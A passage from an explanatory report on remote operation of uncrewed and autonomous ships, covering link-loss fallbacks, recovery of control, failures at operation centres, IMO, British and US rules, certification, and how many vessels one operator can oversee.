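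IMO also expects the ship to be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. If the link is lost, that message cannot get through, so the operator has to infer the ship's state from the plan and the time since the ship's last message. The rules for choosing a fallback must therefore be the same on board and ashore. The operator can still telephone the coastguard or local traffic controllers, as the Dali's pilot did, and the ship can warn nearby vessels by radio if it has power.

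Remotely driven cars have the same problem. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argued in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that it is almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site it cannot handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't steer and the automation is outside the conditions it was designed for.

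Several members of the team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They found that braking this way could also be unsafe under their assumptions. They proposed allowing remote driving only where the car has a dedicated system that can carry out a manoeuvre to minimise risk on its own.

Applied to vessels, this rule would exclude some of the places where operators are most useful, such as a crowded harbour that the automation cannot navigate alone. But a fallback can be much simpler than the voyage. The software may still be able to move the vessel 50 metres out of the channel and hold position. Where it cannot do even that, a support boat could accompany the vessel, since the only other safeguard would be an operator relying on a link that might fail.

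### Regaining control

When the link returns, the vessel should not simply resume where it left off. If the operator ordered a turn just before the failure and the network delivers the order four minutes later, a turn that was right when ordered could put the vessel in front of another ship. Giving each command an expiry time would prevent this.

An unstable link might return for five seconds and fail again, so the vessel could require 30 seconds of unbroken contact before offering control to the operator. Meanwhile, it would send its position, its mode and a list of what it had done during the outage. The vessel would stay in its fallback state until the operator had checked these against a live picture and explicitly accepted control.

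IMO treats recovery as part of the fallback response, which designers should define in advance and be able to test. A test that ends when the vessel stops would be incomplete because it would leave out recovery.

### When the fault is in the centre

If ten vessels each lost their links 1% of the time, independently, they would practically never all be offline together. But if the centre's network fails for one hour a year, all ten are offline for that hour, however good their individual links are.

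All ten vessels then enter their fallback states at about the same time, which could create a hazard if they are working in the same area. If one operator needs three minutes to check each vessel and accept control once the network returns, the last vessel waits 27 minutes for its turn. Each vessel's fallback therefore has to remain safe for the length of the outage plus its wait.

A power cut at the centre would have similar effects. Batteries and a generator help, and control could also pass to a backup centre. British guidance includes this transfer among its training topics. But the backup centre needs people who know what each vessel was doing, and it should not depend on the same power supply, network or login server as the first.

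A software fault can be harder to contain because the link may keep working. Suppose an update makes every console draw vessels 200 metres from their true positions. The heartbeats continue, so no vessel enters a fallback state, and operators may steer several vessels wrongly before anyone suspects the display. Installing the update on one console first, and comparing its positions with those on a console still running the old software, would limit the damage. The operators' company could introduce updates to the vessels in the same way.

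A security breach could make the link dangerous. IMO calls for a separate way to cut a compromised centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state unless another location, possibly on board, can take control. The compromised centre should reconnect only after someone has verified that it is secure.

Neither the failure of a centre nor its recovery should create an intolerable risk around the ship. British rules for small workboats similarly require that no single failure at the centre make a vessel unsafe (Cain and Rousell, 2024, *New Workboat Code Includes Remotely Operated Unmanned Vessels for First Time*).

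### The master and the operator under IMO's Code

The Code requires one human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and to have the means to intervene. The master may be on board or at a remote operation centre, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, though only one can be responsible at a time. The master approves the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it, and should have access to the ship's alarms at all times.

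Remote operators may keep the watch from ashore. They need qualifications at least equal to those the international convention on seafarers' training requires for the work, plus training in remote operation. Companies should not give them tasks they can't carry out safely from the centre. The control they use to override the navigation system should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of that system. This independence helps protect against spreading faults, because a stop button that works through the failed software may fail with it.

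These provisions are voluntary for now. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reported that IMO's Maritime Safety Committee expected to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan an "experience-building phase". IMO's road map includes a common template for collecting data, a place to store them and a series of summary reports. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, but the road map allows the second date to change.

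The data could answer some questions that company descriptions leave open, if the template covers interventions and lost links as well as accidents. The Code already calls for logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, and that are kept for at least 30 days. That is long enough to investigate a collision, but companies would need to keep the records longer to study a fault that appears twice a year.

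The Code's scope is a more immediate limitation. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but most vessels now in service are much smaller. IMO invited governments to apply the Code to smaller ships "as far as practicable". The Code also excludes government ships on non-commercial service. The NOAA vessel on Lake Erie was outside the Code for both reasons, and X18 was far too small to be covered.

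### British, American and class rules

Small uncrewed vessels therefore depend mainly on national rules. Britain's Workboat Code Edition 3, in force since December 2023, covers workboats under 24 metres. The UK Maritime Innovation Hub's *Autonomy MASS* describes a separate approval process for larger autonomous vessels that use innovative technology.

Under British guidance, each vessel has one master in command, who must be physically present at a remote operation centre and readily available to take control. A pilot monitoring from home would satisfy this only if the home qualified as such a centre. If a company can't provide the minimum staff, the vessel should enter a safe state until the company can. The owner must not prevent the master from making a decision needed for safety, a rule that addresses the commercial pressure described in CHIRP's capsize report.

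Cain and Rousell report that the British regulator decides case by case whether one operator may control several vessels.

Britain is also trying out a certificate for remote operators. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* describes the scheme as voluntary. It has an operational level and a management level, and candidates for either must also hold a seafarer's or fishing officer's certificate. The gamers in the canal ferry experiment could therefore not qualify on gaming skill alone.

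The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) requires operators to work at least 400 hours over 50 days within five years and take a refresher course to keep their certificate. That is only ten full-time weeks. If a vessel needed an urgent takeover once every 500 hours on average, an operator with one vessel would have a 45% chance of encountering none in 400 hours, and the refresher course would then be their only recent practice.

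The agency also accepts remote watchkeeping as experience for renewing a seafarer's certificate. This makes it easier for ships' officers to move ashore, but over time the certificate may become weaker evidence that its holder has recently handled a ship while aboard.

The United States has fewer rules for remote operation. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains IMO's Code and its timetable but sets no national limit on vessels per operator. The Coast Guard had not yet published its draft circular on best practices when the NTSB reported on the Lake Erie collision. American operators therefore have to follow the ordinary collision regulations without a national standard for what a remote watch should involve.

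Classification societies, which certify ships, also set rules. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) summarises those of one society, DNV. In 2024 DNV introduced four labels for autonomous and remotely operated ships, covering navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each label includes one code for how the function operates and another for where control lies. A separate DNV standard lists the skills that operators ashore need.

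A label can therefore show that a ship's navigation is remotely controlled while its engineering is not, but it can't show whether the whole arrangement is safe. DNV expects approval to remain case by case even under IMO's Code, with a risk assessment and tests for each project.

### Certifying a centre

IMO wants a remote operation centre to hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Inspectors would test the centre and ship together, record any restrictions and the quality of the link, and return for regular surveys. Major software changes could require an extra survey.

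Much of the work behind those certificates would be the same. Neurohr and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, noted that existing methods treat the centre as part of each ship's risk assessment. They proposed a database of hazards for a generic centre, which assessors could reuse for different ships. It would cover technical hazards, such as a failed display, and human ones, such as an operator missing an alarm. They derived its categories from a diagram of the functions that a ship and its centre perform, then considered which analysis methods could identify the hazards in each category.

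The proposal addresses a gap in the research. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which STPA was the only method researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and centre. Another review found only two risk models that dealt with this communication. The Neurohr paper presents a concept, so it does not show that a database would speed up certification or help find more hazards.

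Reuse could also spread mistakes. If nobody had entered one-way link failures in the database, every assessment that relied on it might omit them. Assessors could reduce this risk by doing a fresh analysis for a few ships each year and adding whatever the database had missed.

Another weakness of certifying each ship with its centre is that assessors could assume in ten separate assessments that the same operator was free to help. IMO's answer is a master plan for watchkeeping at any centre with several ships. Every country that has approved staffing for one of those ships must also approve the plan, so adding a second ship may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the first approval. The plan's success will depend on whether it covers simultaneous emergencies as well as the ordinary workload.

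### One vessel or several

The Code allows a ship only one master at a time, but it does not settle how many ships one person may command. An IMO working group had earlier raised the possibility of one master for several ships, according to a draft British paper published by the Council of the EU.

In *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, Gilissen (2026) described the industry beginning to shift from one operator controlling one vessel to operators overseeing several. This arrangement needs far fewer people. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave and sickness. Ten vessels with an operator each therefore need 42 people, but only between eight and nine if each operator oversees five vessels.

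Sharing an operator among vessels could also improve safety, because an operator who checks several vessels may stay more alert than one who watches a single quiet vessel. Giving each vessel its own operator does not guarantee safety, since VICAR 602 hit a scull even with two watchers to itself.

The argument for giving each operator only one vessel is that, in an emergency, the operator doesn't have to choose between vessels, remember which one is on the screen or leave another unwatched. The canal ferry experiment offers some support, since results were poorer with three vessels. This arrangement would also mean that vessels don't have to queue for an operator after a network failure, but it would not protect against a display fault shared by the whole centre.

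The evidence does not support a single ratio of operators to vessels. The ratio should depend on whether the other vessels can operate safely on their own while the operator deals with one. On the open sea, with a tested fallback and little traffic, several probably can. In a harbour or a busy lane, where stopping is dangerous and an operator may have to start taking over within seconds, each vessel needs someone's full attention.

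An operator might therefore supervise five vessels offshore and pass four of them to colleagues before the fifth enters port. IMO already expects a console that handles several ships to let its operator delegate one ship's alarms to another console. But the colleagues need time to learn what the vessels are doing, and enough spare capacity to take them. The centre has to arrange the handover before the fifth vessel reaches the harbour entrance, because an operator who is steering around a ferry can't brief colleagues properly.
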